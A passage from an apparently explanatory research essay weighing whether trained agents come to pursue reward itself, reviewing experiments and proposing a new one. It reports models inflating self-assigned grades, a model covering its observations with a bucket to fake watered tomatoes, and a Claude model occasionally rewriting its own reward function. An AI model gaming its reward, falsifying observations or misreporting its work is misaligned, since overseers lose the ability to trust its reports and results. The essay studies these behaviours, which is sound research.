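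On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The difference, 0.37, is a reasonable estimate of how much control over the reward added to the gap. The 0.55 may exaggerate the models' overconfidence, because the external score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

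Both sides of the dispute predict this result. An agent that wanted reward would give itself top grades. But the update strengthens any output that comes before a high reward, and in the Selfgrade condition the high grade is the reward, so the models could have learned to write high numbers without having any goal about reward. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. Since correct answers earned nothing by themselves, skill retained from earlier training seems a simpler explanation.

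Çağatan and Zhao tested something nearer to a delusion box. In the tomato-watering gridworld, an agent gets reward for every tomato that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Untrained GPT-5-mini collected an average observed reward of 13.3, but its hidden score, which counted only tomatoes it really watered, was 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. An agent that understood the bucket and wanted reward would have stayed under it and earned about 55. The prompts also didn't describe the rewards, so a gap between the two scores is poor evidence of what a model was pursuing. In another gridworld, a model earned a high safety score by walking into an interruption tile that it mistook for something to collect.

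They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on reward. Observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, because the models were competent enough at the start to settle into a rewarding routine before they found the intended one. This complicates Turner's argument, because limited exploration preserves the habits an agent learns first, and those may already be the wrong ones. However, the training runs used four other gridworlds without the bucket, so they don't show whether training would teach a model to falsify its observations.

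In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, ending with access to its own reward function. The model changed the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites this as evidence for his view, but a low rate could also mean that the model rarely noticed the opportunity or had learned from other training to leave such code alone.

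These results are evidence about whether trained agents come to resemble AIXI. They can't show that AIXI itself would leave its sensor alone, because AIXI maximises reward by definition. Language models are an awkward test of the resemblance because their training text includes many descriptions of machines that seize their own reward, and a model that tampers may be imitating those machines.

### An experiment that could separate the two sides

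A better test would begin with agents that have never read such text. Researchers could train them from scratch in a simulated workshop where a sensor reports every widget correctly and no agent can reach the sensor. Pursuing widgets and pursuing reports would then earn the same reward. Some agents would be model-free, and others would plan with a learned model of reward.

After training, the researchers would freeze the agents' weights so that the test could not strengthen a new habit. They would let the agents watch other robots rewire their sensors and check that the agents could predict the results. Each agent would then choose between a bench with plenty of metal but a disconnected sensor and one with no metal but a sensor it could rewire. Repeating the choice with unfamiliar sensors and tools would help distinguish a goal from a habit of reaching for a particular switch.

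If Turner is right about model-free agents, they should mostly choose the metal, including the ones that predict the rewiring correctly. His critics should expect the planners to choose the sensor, and more often the further ahead they look. The researchers could also train some model-free agents with a sensor that sometimes miscounts in various ways. If those agents chose to rewire an unfamiliar sensor while the others chose metal, imperfect rewards would be enough to produce a reward optimizer without any built-in planning.
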